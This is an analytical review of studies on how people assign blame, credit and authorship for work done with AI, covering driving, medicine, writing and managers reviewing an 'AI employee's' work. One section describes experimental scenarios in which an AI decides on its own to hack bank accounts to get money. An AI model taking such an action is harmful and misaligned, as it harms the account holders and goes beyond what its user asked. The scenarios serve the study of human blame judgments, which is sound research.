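In *My Fault, Not AI's Fault*, Du, Lins and colleagues (2024) presented 466 participants with both successes and failures in work with generative AI, a comparison the loan experiments lack, and asked whom they held accountable. Employees named mainly themselves in both cases, though they assigned some accountability to other actors. They could still have a self-serving bias, because someone who took 80% of the accountability for success and 60% for failure would take most of it both times. The paper's subtitle says that this bias affects these judgments. In most jobs, employees also have to answer for their work whoever made the mistake, so participants may have named themselves only because they know this rule.

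The title of Meyer, Schwede and colleagues (2023), in *Users taking the blame?*, suggests a similar result, but they found the opposite. Participants imagined feeling ill and describing their symptoms to a humanoid robot at a doctor's office. The robot gave a diagnosis, failed to give one, or failed and passed them to a human doctor who gave it. In a second experiment, the robot recommended a treatment at a dermatologist's office. Participants rated their own responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7:

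| Outcome | Diagnosis (325 people) | Treatment (249 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.95 | 3.65 |
| Failure | 2.61 | 2.07 |
| Failure, then help from a human | 3.14 | 2.79 |

The gaps between success and failure are roughly 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations, similar to the average effect that Mezulis and colleagues found. In the second experiment, Meyer and colleagues also asked about the robot and the firm. Participants held the firm much more responsible after a failure than after a success (5.66 against 4.61), while the robot's rating hardly rose.

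However, these patients had good reason to rate themselves low after a failure, because nothing they did stopped the robot from making a diagnosis. They could reasonably claim a small part in a success, since describing symptoms clearly helps. The participants were also customers, and an employee who is supposed to check the machine's work has less excuse for a low self-rating after a failure.

Describing the same act to everyone and varying only who did it is a cleaner test of whether people favour themselves. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) tested this in preregistered studies with 1,259 people in total. In one scenario, either the participant or a stranger called Alex chose an "Assertive" setting for a self-driving Tesla, which then hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50, people gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0.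 They also rated the car as slightly more capable of perceiving and acting for itself when it was their own.

The next study shows more clearly when people excuse themselves, because participants favoured themselves over a stranger only when an AI's advice gave them an excuse. Either the participant or a stranger called Riley had $10 to share with somebody, asked an AI system called Delphi whether keeping $8 was ethical, and then kept it. When Delphi had approved, people judged themselves more leniently than Riley (−11.6 against −20.8). When Delphi had disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 against −12.9). One reported figure in this study must be wrong, because an overall difference of four points between oneself and Riley cannot explain a quarter of the variation in ratings with a standard deviation of about 30. The two comparisons above don't depend on that figure.

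Dong and Bocian's findings are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, though they may seem to conflict. People can hold a human more responsible for a mistake made with an AI than for one made with a colleague, and still be more lenient with themselves than with others.

### Crashes in which driver and car both err

Observers have no blame of their own to avoid, so if they also blame the human, self-protection cannot be the reason. Awad, Levine and co-authors (2020) described a car with two drivers, one driving and the other monitoring and able to intervene. Either could be a person or a machine. The car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how far each caused the death.

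In the first study, when only the monitoring driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants rated that driver about 64 points higher than the other driver. Whether the driver at fault was a person or a machine made almost no difference. When both drivers made mistakes, the main driver by failing to swerve and the monitoring driver by failing to intervene, participants rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies.

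The gap arose because people blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a person. The average machine rating was 68 when both drivers were machines, 57 when a machine drove and a person monitored, and 53 when a person drove and a machine monitored, even though the machine had done the same thing each time. The machine was blamed less even when its job was to catch the person's mistakes, so people weren't simply blaming whoever had the duty to supervise.

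*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that puts the total at almost 5,000 respondents, reports that people blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars. That is true on average, but the size of this gap varied widely. With realistic newspaper articles as the scenarios, it was 10.7 points among 375 people online but only 2.6 points in the best sample, a nationally representative one of 2,000 Americans.

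Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference in three studies with 628 people on driving, medicine and the military. The human and the machine acted independently in the scenarios, and participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. These results are consistent with the crashes in which one driver was at fault. They also suggest that people stop blaming a machine less than a person once they see it as acting on its own.

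### When the AI chooses to do harm

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested the importance of autonomy more directly by changing who makes the harmful decision. In their scenarios, an AI system or a person hacks bank accounts, and somebody loses money. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

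| What happens | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hack and the AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hack and the human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the AI more when it had chosen to hack, and blamed the human more when the AI had only followed orders. This supports Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation but also limits their result, because the loan scenario doesn't specify how much the AI decided, and readers may have pictured a fairly passive tool. An employee whose AI agent chooses its own methods could expect observers to blame the agent more. But an AI that also chose the goal received about as much blame as one that chose only the method.

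People still blamed humans more than AIs for the same choice. A human who decided to hack got 94 points of blame, and an AI that did so got 74. A human who merely asked for money got 50, and an AI that did so got 26.

The wording of the description could also change how people assigned blame. In one study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the human had only asked for money, blame on the human fell from 50 to 28 under this description, although the request was the same. The two descriptions went to separately recruited samples, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Adding the company that built the AI also lowered blame ratings for the human user but not for the AI. An incident report that breaks a system into its components might therefore reduce blame on the operator even if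 it adds no new facts about what the operator did.

### Credit for a warning

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied how people assign responsibility for good and bad outcomes when a driver has a much simpler AI, a car assistant that gives alerts by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. They recruited 746 people online for the study at LMU Munich and had them rate responsibility from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, participants rated the AI 47 points more responsible if it had been active than if it had been inactive, and the driver 28 points less. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated an active AI 137 points more responsible than an inactive one, and the driver 43 points less responsible if the AI had been active.

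Participants therefore gave an active AI far more credit for an avoided crash than blame for a crash, a difference of 86 points. They held the driver with an active assistant about equally responsible either way. These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to scapegoat machines. Some of the difference may be fair, because a warning before an avoided crash probably helped, while a driver who crashes despite a warning may have ignored it. The researchers also recruited participants for the two outcomes in separate stages, so the comparison between credit and blame was not randomized.

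In a follow-up with 194 people, the assistant did not use AI, and switching it on had no reliable effect on how participants rated the assistant or the driver. Longin and colleagues infer that people share responsibility only with something they regard as intelligent, even though participants in the main study mostly described the AI as a tool. The follow-up described only crashes, so it cannot show whether people would also credit an ordinary warning system for preventing one.

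### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

Observers can matter a great deal to a professional when they sit on a jury. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what an AI system had found in the same scan:

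| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses abnormalities | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Bernstein uses the term "AI penalty" for the extra liability radiologists face when the AI's finding was correct, and suggests that jurors think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

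Some of the penalty may be justified, because a radiologist who overrules an AI has had a warning. Suppose 10% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. After a flag, the chance of a bleed is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%. Without a flag, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) = 1.2%. A radiologist who misses a bleed after a flag has ignored a 50% risk, and by Chockler and Halpern's definition, the degree of blame depends on what the person knew. By the same reasoning, jurors should be much more forgiving when the AI also missed the bleed, but they were only slightly more forgiving until they learned the AI's error rate.

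How many times a radiologist reviews a scan can also affect how careful they look to a jury. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up by the same team in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed. Almost 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The radiologist's conclusion was wrong in the same way in both versions. The medical news site AJMC (2026) notes that a second reading may not help when the AI misses the abnormality. Real jurors also hear lawyers and expert witnesses and have to agree on a verdict, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court.

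### Why results from live tasks and scenarios differ

Stakes are the most obvious difference between described and live experiments. Taking the blame for an imaginary loan has no consequences, while a player who has just lost a game may want to defend their ability. In Study 3 of the loan experiments, participants who felt more threatened by their teammate, whether human or AI, took less responsibility themselves, which hints that such feelings matter. But stakes can explain only part of the difference in results, because they are small in live experiments too, and Meyer and colleagues found a gap between success and failure with nothing at stake.

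Control over the task probably matters more, because people who have just done a task remember their own efforts and often overrate their performance, and both can lead them to blame the machine. Someone who reads about a loan team has no such memories and usually no inflated view of their own lending ability. They have only a job description, so they consider who could have changed the decision and naturally pick the human.

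Ambiguity also works differently in described scenarios and live tasks. The loan scenario leaves the cause as unclear as many live tasks do, but readers have no private impressions to interpret in their own favour. Excuses are even harder to make when researchers state exactly who did what, as in the crash and hacking scenarios. Delphi's approval of a selfish choice gave people an excuse, which they used more for themselves than for Riley.

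Experiments with imagined mistakes may overstate self-blame, because accepting responsibility makes people look good and is easy when the mistake isn't real. Nyilasy and colleagues checked for this kind of self-presentation in Study 1 with statements such as "I always tell the truth" and found that it made no difference. But those statements measure how virtuous people claim to be in general, not whether they would accept blame in front of a manager.

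Finally, most people in live experiments judge themselves, while many scenarios ask people to judge somebody else. Coutts and colleagues found that outsiders weighed good and bad feedback evenly, but team members did not. Awad and Levine point out that the large gaps earlier research found between hypothetical and real responses mostly concerned what people would do themselves, and less how they would judge others. The verdicts on drivers and radiologists are therefore probably a better guide to real observers than the loan experiments are to real employees. After a real mistake, an employee may sincerely blame the AI while a manager who was not involved blames the employee.

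## Studies of who gets credit for AI-assisted work

Most of the described scenarios end in failure, so we can learn little from them about who gets credit when work with AI goes well. Researchers have studied credit mainly through writing, where someone has to decide whose name goes on the text.

### Why credit may be harder to earn than blame

The credit–blame asymmetry is the thesis that using generative AI makes credit harder to earn and leaves the standard for blame unchanged. It comes from *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), in which Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

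- People deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice to bring it about.
- People can deserve blame for a bad outcome just because they were careless, even if they meant no harm.
- Generative AI lets people produce useful text with little effort or skill.
- It does not release them from the duty to take care over how they use that text.

Someone who publishes a chatbot's answer after a quick glance gets little credit if the answer helps people but full blame if it harms them.

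Talent can replace effort as a basis for credit. An editor who sees in ten seconds that a draft has buried its best point deserves credit for seeing it. Effort alone may not be enough. Cao (2026) points out in *What Makes Creation Human?* that a person can enter prompt after prompt and then pick a favourite, yet mostly choose among options that the system provided. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether the person's own reasons shape how the work develops, however many steps they carry out themselves.

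Generative AI also doesn't always save much effort. Suppose a user spends a weekend on a report with a chatbot, decides the argument, throws away two drafts, checks every figure and rewrites most of the prose. The AI has saved some typing, but the user has put in plenty of effort and skill and deserves credit for both. The asymmetry therefore applies to low-effort use and shrinks as the user does more. But readers see only the finished report, so they can't tell this user from one who typed a single prompt.

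The duty of care may stay the same while the work needed to fulfil it grows, because people who use generated text have to find out where each fact came from, which they would already know if they had written from their own notes. Credit and blame can also be uneven without AI. A manager who signs an assistant's letter without reading it gets little credit if it is good and plenty of blame if it is libellous. Generative AI puts many more people in the position of answering for text they didn't write.

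### How observers judged a blog post

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested the thesis on 1,802 people in four countries. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Robin either wrote the post without AI, used a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or used a model personalized by further training on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

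| Change in the average rating | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard model instead of no AI | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 | – |
| Credit: personalized instead of standard model | +14.3 | +17.6 | +5.1 (not significant) | +17.6 |
| Blame: standard model instead of no AI | +11.4 | +5.5 (not significant) | −3.1 (not significant) | – |
| Blame: personalized instead of standard model | +1.8 (not significant) | −2.7 (not significant) | +5.3 | +3.7 (not significant) |

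(A programming error spoiled the versions without AI in Singapore.)

The results support the credit half of the thesis well. Robin received less credit with a standard model than without AI in all three countries where the two were compared. A personalized model restored much of that credit, although the gain in China could be due to chance. With the personalized model, Robin's credit was four to seven points lower than without AI, which is not a significant difference. Robin did no more work on this post with the personalized model than with the standard one, so participants seem to have counted Robin's earlier writing. They may also have thought the post was closer to Robin's own views.

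The evidence on blame is more mixed. As Earp and colleagues had predicted, personalization made no clear difference. The increase in China was no longer significant once they accounted for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology. But British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of AI than for using none. The American increase was not significant, but only because the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Without that correction, the p-value would be about 0.04. Blame ratings also varied less than credit ratings, with a standard deviation in the UK of roughly 17 points against 25, possibly because many participants were already near the top of the scale and had little room to go higher. So using AI may increase blame for careless publishing, perhaps because skimming a text is more negligent when you didn't write it yourself.

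Participants gave Robin more blame than credit in every condition, even when Robin used no AI, so that gap can't be an effect of AI. Earp and colleagues also caution against comparing the two scales directly. No condition described a user who worked hard with a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether observers would give that user full credit. The researchers collected the data in mid-2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and far fewer people used such tools at work.

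### Which contributions earn credit

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a text at work with a partner. The partner was a colleague for half of them and an AI system for the other half. The employees rated the authorship each contribution deserved on a scale from −3 (the employee is the sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to 3 (the partner is the sole author).

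| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Wrote a few sentences | −1.74 | −1.38 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote the whole text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the whole text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

Participants gave a partner more credit for ideas and substance than for grammar or style. They gave an AI less credit than a colleague for most contributions, and the differences in the table are statistically significant except those for new ideas and unrequested texts. An AI got significantly more credit for writing the whole text unprompted than for writing it on request, so participants thought they deserved some credit just for asking. Several explained that the text would not exist without a person to start it, and that a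 person has to answer for it.

The −0.67 result probably shows overclaiming if the question is who caused the text to exist, because both sides wrote the same amount. But credit is recognition that an agent deserves, and many people think that software deserves none. One participant in He and colleagues' survey wrote that attribution exists to settle who gets paid, and that machines do not get paid. The scale gives participants no way to say that some of the credit for AI-assisted work belongs to nobody, a view central to the credit–blame asymmetry, so any credit they withheld from the AI automatically went to themselves. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) avoids this problem by asking writers separately how much they and the AI each contributed to the ideas, structure and wording.

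### What users feel they own and what they sign

People who make something with AI often claim more authorship in public than they feel in private. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each made four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and posted them on a blog-style website. They wrote one card themselves. For the other three, the language model GPT-3 gave them a draft in which they could change up to 30 words, a choice of three cards, and a single finished card. When asked whom each text should belong to, participants placed all three kinds of AI-assisted card much closer to the AI than they placed the card they had written. Yet for each of these kinds, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

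In a second study, 96 people each received two finished cards. The researchers said that an AI had written one and that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, though GPT-3 had produced both. Participants felt that the "AI" card was slightly more their own (a difference of 0.21 standard deviations). This time they chose the author or authors from a list:

| | AI ghostwriter | Human ghostwriter |
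|---|---|---|
| Participants who named the ghostwriter | 71 (74%) | 79 (82%) |
| Participants who did not | 25 (26%) | 17 (18%) |

Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit an AI less readily than a human, and report a very strong result (χ² = 31.92). That figure can't come from these counts, because the same people judged both cards, and when the totals differ by only eight, the test they used can't give a value above 8. The correct p-value could be anywhere from below 0.01 to above 0.2, depending on how many participants named one ghostwriter and not the other. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that people treat an AI ghostwriter worse than a human one.

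The difference between the two studies is much larger. When people couldn't edit the finished card, seven of 30 named the AI in the first study's blank field, and 71 of 96 named it in the second, where it was on a list. Many people in the first study may not have thought of entering software under "author". A list also signals that naming the AI is acceptable. Either way, a small change to a form may increase honest attribution more than an appeal to people's conscience. People also sign cards with printed verses, so signing a postcard is a weak claim to have composed it.

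In the first study, actually personalizing the model made no detectable difference to participants' sense of ownership. This doesn't contradict Earp and colleagues, because all of Draxler and colleagues' participants believed the model was personalized, even those who got the ordinary version.

*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people in August 2026 to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own work and one that did not. Most of the 64 usable responses came from highly educated people who use AI heavily, so the survey is better for suggesting ideas than for estimating percentages. Respondents kept a sense of ownership when they led the work, went back and forth with the AI or rewrote its output. They lost it when they only approved the output, which one respondent described as being "in the loop" but not "in charge".

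Without AI, respondents could definitely have done 42% of the tasks they owned and 63% of the tasks they disowned. Two people had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and were proud of the books they made with AI. The disowned tasks were more often routine emails and formatting that respondents could easily have done themselves and were glad to hand over. This pattern fits Cao's view of authorship better than the view that authorship depends on how much effort a person puts in.

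Wei and colleagues also describe a programmer who did not understand the code an AI had written, did not regard it as their own work and felt no responsibility for fixing it later. If the code fails, colleagues will probably still blame the programmer, since Robin's quick skim did not reduce blame, and this may surprise someone who took no credit for the code.

### Tracing who decided what

To know whether users claim too much credit, researchers need an independent estimate of what the AI contributed. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that earlier studies found gaps between how much authorship people claim and how much they contributed, but that few measured both systematically.

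In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between how people describe working with AI and who they say is in charge. They studied 120 interviews with creative professionals, which an AI interviewer conducted for the AI company Anthropic. Many interviewees described using AI extensively but insisted they were fully in charge. The researchers sorted common phrases into human agency ("I make decisions") and AI agency ("I use AI"), and found much more AI agency in accounts of the working process than in answers about who was in charge of it.

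The questions could produce this pattern. People will say "I use AI" when asked how AI fits into their process, and talk about decisions when asked who drives them. Nine professionals from related fields also read the interviews, without the answers about control, and estimated the AI's share. Their averages were 32% of the ideas and 24% of the authorship, which is compatible with a human in charge. The rater of one photographer's interview gave the AI 90% for both. The photographer had used AI to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress, exactly as a client had requested, and claimed to drive the creative decisions "most of the time". The photographer and the rater may have agreed on the facts and disagreed about whether decisions or execution should count. Vintar and colleagues interpret the mismatch as self-deception, but acknowledge that their results support this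 only weakly.

Goal-level attribution separates decisions from execution. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a tool called CoTrace in which language models analyse a conversation between a user and an AI. The tool:

1. identifies what the conversation is meant to produce, such as a travel plan, and splits each message into single actions, which it labels as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither;
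2. lists the requirements that the result has to meet, such as "include a rest stop after lunch", and records who introduced or changed each one;
3. estimates how far each earlier action influenced each requirement, directly or indirectly;
4. adds up the influence of each party.

In symbols, the contribution of party p to requirement r in role ρ is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where the sum covers every action a that p took in that role, and I is the action's estimated influence. Suppose the AI suggests an easier afternoon, and the user then asks for a rest stop after lunch. If the user's request has an influence of 1 and the AI's suggestion 0.5 (invented weights), the AI gets a third of the credit for shaping that requirement. A tool that looked only at who typed the request would give the AI none.

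Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations. Depending on the type of task, the AI did 96–99% of the execution but only 11–26% of the goal-shaping. It contributed more to small decisions than to goal-shaping, introducing 47% of the detailed requirements in chats about data analysis and 33% in chats about academic writing. Users can hand over more of these decisions without meaning to. In simulations where one AI played the user, vague instructions raised the assistant's share of new requirements from 31% to 70%.

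Ten people then planned a trip with an AI, rated their own and the AI's contributions on a scale from 1 to 5, and rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Nine of them noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but realized that they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On average, participants lowered their rating of their own share of the execution by 1.8 points, but raised their own share of goal-shaping by 0.2 and lowered the AI's by 0.4. If CoTrace's analysis was right, they had greatly overestimated how much of the work they did, but the ratings don't show that they generally overestimated their role in setting its direction. They may also have moved towards CoTrace's numbers just because they had seen them.

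### Why people claim too much

Users may claim too much credit because they judge their own contribution in a self-serving way. They may also have honestly failed to notice what the AI contributed, or they may know and not mention it because they expect to lose credit.

None of the studies in which users claimed ownership or authorship compared successes with failures, so they can't detect a self-serving bias. Users who overestimate how much they contributed to a travel plan may have only an egocentric bias.

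The evidence for honest mistakes is better. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember which of their work they created with AI. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study changed their minds as soon as they saw an analysis of their own conversations, while people determined to protect their self-image might have resisted. The postcard writers, however, can't have overlooked the AI's role, because they said that the text belonged to it. They still left the AI out, possibly because it did not occur to them to declare it.

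Fear of losing credit explains some of that silence. One postcard writer worried that people would be offended to learn that the sender hadn't bothered to write. Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents worried that others would think they had done no work. One was not ashamed of the work but would still be careful about disclosing AI use because of the stigma. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* mentions workers who would be embarrassed if their peers knew they had used a code assistant. Earp and colleagues' results suggest that such fears are realistic, since Robin received between 12 and 25 fewer points of credit for using a standard model. People commonly hide AI use at work for this reason, and doing so need not involve any bias, because they may judge their own contribution quite accurately.

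One experiment could separate self-serving bias, honest mistakes and fear of losing credit. Researchers could tell randomly chosen users that their work with an AI had succeeded or failed, ask for their share of the credit or blame both anonymously and in front of a manager, and then show them a record of who had contributed what. If people have a self-serving bias, they would claim a larger share after success than after failure, even anonymously. Honest mistakes should shrink when people see the record, and fear of losing credit should affect answers mainly in front of the manager.

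Because of this distinction, a record of contributions can correct a user's memory but can't show how much credit a contribution deserves. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), which describes a tool that links human and AI edits to regions of an image, notes that people do not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and use CoTrace to review students' conversations with a chatbot. The two broadly agreed on how one student had used the AI, but one gave that student's work 0 and the other left it at 100.

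A record of AI use can make matters worse for people who are afraid of losing credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) discusses Chinese newsrooms where journalists used AI widely but avoided telling colleagues, who might have thought them lazy or careless. Ye argues that if managers treat a log of AI use as proof that someone did less real work, employees have good reason to switch to private tools that keep no log. The organization then loses the record it would need to find out who made a mistake.

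## Experiments on delegating to AI and checking its work

Employees may hide that they used AI if they expect to lose credit for it. They may also change how they work if they expect the AI to be blamed for mistakes, for instance by checking its output less carefully. They make this choice before anything goes wrong, so researchers can study it without waiting for an accident.

### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

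Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers review a document differently when told that an "AI employee" wrote it. They use this term for an AI agent (software that can take actions as well as produce text) that a company has given a standing role. Their invented example, Heath Ledger, has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders for a finance team, but a human manager must approve any payment.

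The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 respondents returned for an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The documents were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers. The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from:

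- **AI tool:** the manager had recently started using an AI tool and had drafted the documents with it.
- **AI employee:** ALEX-3, an AI that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart, had drafted them.
- **Human employee:** Alex, a person who had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart, had drafted them.

Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, so differences in quality can't explain differences in how managers reviewed them. But the first two accounts differ in who produced the drafts as well as in the label. The manager produced them with a new tool in the first account, while a subordinate with six months in the job produced them in the second. Managers could reasonably feel less responsible for a subordinate's draft than for their own. The human employee is a useful comparison because he or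 she is also a subordinate with six months in the job.

Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors, with recall, the share of errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.50.

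Managers could then ask for someone else to review the documents too. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 98% of the comparison group did so when the request carried no penalty, so the researchers also asked a version with stakes. In that version, managers who requested a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organization's leaders and anyone else.

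### No average effect, but a difference in one subgroup

Across the whole sample, whether managers read about an AI tool or an AI employee made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Average accuracy was 0.48 with the AI tool and 0.003 lower with the AI employee. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so an overall drop of more than about 8% is unlikely.

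The researchers did find differences among managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on their charts | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Requested another review, with tickets at stake | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability given to themselves | 51 | 42 | 57 |
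| Accountability given to the AI system | 19 | 27 | 0 |
| Accountability given to their team | 21 | 24 | 28 |

(The last two columns add the estimated effects to the AI tool group's averages.)

With an AI employee instead of an AI tool, these managers' accuracy fell by 7 points, or 16%, and their requests for another review rose by 22 points, or 44%. They also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Managers at other organizations showed no similar changes.

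These figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026) describes a later version that reports 17% fewer errors caught and the same changes in requests and accountability.

### How strong is the subgroup result?

The subgroup is small. The draft does not give its size, but 23% of 813 managers would be about 190, or roughly 60 for each account of the drafts. In groups that size, the 22-point rise in requests is about 14 people.

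The claim that organization charts matter is supported only if the AI employee affects managers with AI agents on their charts differently from managers without them. A rough test of each difference, using the draft's standard errors, gives p-values of about 0.004 for requests, 0.03 for accuracy, 0.06 for the accountability managers gave themselves and 0.08 for the accountability they gave the AI. The shift in accountability therefore misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall in accuracy meets it, but misses the threshold of 0.01 set by a standard correction for testing five kinds of outcome.

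That correction is reasonable because the trial's public registration mentions neither accountability nor organization charts, although the full analysis plan is not public. The registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists five kinds of main outcome: error detection, requests for review and delegation, confidence, preferences about governance, and attitudes to AI. According to Heil, the split by organization chart was not the researchers' main planned split. Researchers who divide a sample in several ways have a good chance of finding an effect in one of them by luck. Wiles and colleagues also split managers by daily AI use, technology industry and company size, and none of these splits reproduced the pattern.

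Organizations with AI agents on their charts also differ from others in ways that the researchers could not randomize. They are larger, and 43% of their respondents were in the lowest of three management ranks, against 30% elsewhere. Junior managers may be more used to passing work up for approval, but the draft does not test whether rank explains the result. The experiment can show that these managers responded to the description of ALEX-3. To show that the chart caused their response, a company would have to add an agent to the charts of randomly chosen teams only.

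In their draft, Wiles and colleagues repeat the analysis with the human employee as the baseline to check that managers were not just reacting to the word "employee". This adds no evidence because it is the same regression with its terms rearranged, so the key estimates are identical to the last digit. The table above is more informative because it shows that managers in the subgroup were more accurate and asked for fewer extra reviews with a human employee than with a tool, which is the opposite of what happened with the AI employee.

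The evidence for the rise in requests for review is fairly convincing. The fall in accuracy is plausible but needs to be replicated, and the evidence for the shift in accountability is only suggestive.

### Holding an AI accountable when nobody can punish it

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between the party that people hold responsible and the party that an organization can sanction. Managers gave 28 points to their team, whose members could lose a bonus, get more training or move to another job. They also gave 27 points to the AI employee, which can't face any of these consequences. If an error gets through, the organization will probably hold the manager who signed off on the work accountable.

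The gap can matter before anything fails. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a budget contains a serious error, which a careful check would certainly catch. If the error gets through, the firm will impose a $1,000 penalty, and the check takes $45 worth of the manager's time. The manager treats the shares of accountability in the table as shares of that penalty:

- With an AI tool, the manager expects to bear 51% of the penalty. The expected loss without a check is 0.1 × 0.51 × $1,000 = $51, so the check is worthwhile.
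- With an AI employee, the manager expects to bear 42%. The expected loss is $42, so the manager skips the check.

But the firm can't collect anything from the AI. If the firm takes the full $1,000 from the manager, the manager's expected loss was $100 all along, and the manager misjudged the risk. If it punishes the manager for only 42% of the loss, it makes skipping the check sensible. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work, to prevent both outcomes.

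However, the managers may not have meant that the AI should face consequences. They had to split 100 points, so some who considered themselves fully answerable may still have given the AI a share for writing the drafts. Asking separately who caused the errors and who should face consequences would show how large the gap is.

The results also differ from those of the loan experiments, where Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. In the full sample here, managers gave themselves almost the same number of points with an AI employee (about 58) as with a human one (56). In the subgroup, they gave themselves fewer points with the AI. Managers may feel differently about a subordinate than about a teammate, and they were reviewing drafts rather than explaining a serious failure.

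### Why managers might check less

Wiles thinks managers stop seeing the work as their own. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares an AI tool to a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet usually blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made the mistake. One manager told the researchers that when an agent called Kevin goes wrong, colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

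The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports Wiles's further suggestion that managers may blame an AI employee's errors on the technical team or on the executives who wanted AI employees. The draft gives little support for the part about executives. In the subgroup, managers assigned slightly less accountability to leaders with an AI employee, about 5 points compared with 8. The question had no separate option for the technical team.

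If managers check less because they feel less accountable, the two changes should generally occur together, but they did not at organizations with fewer than about 1,000 employees. Managers there gave an AI employee 5.5 more points of accountability than an AI tool, a clearer shift than the one in the organization-chart subgroup (p ≈ 0.006), but their accuracy did not fall at all.

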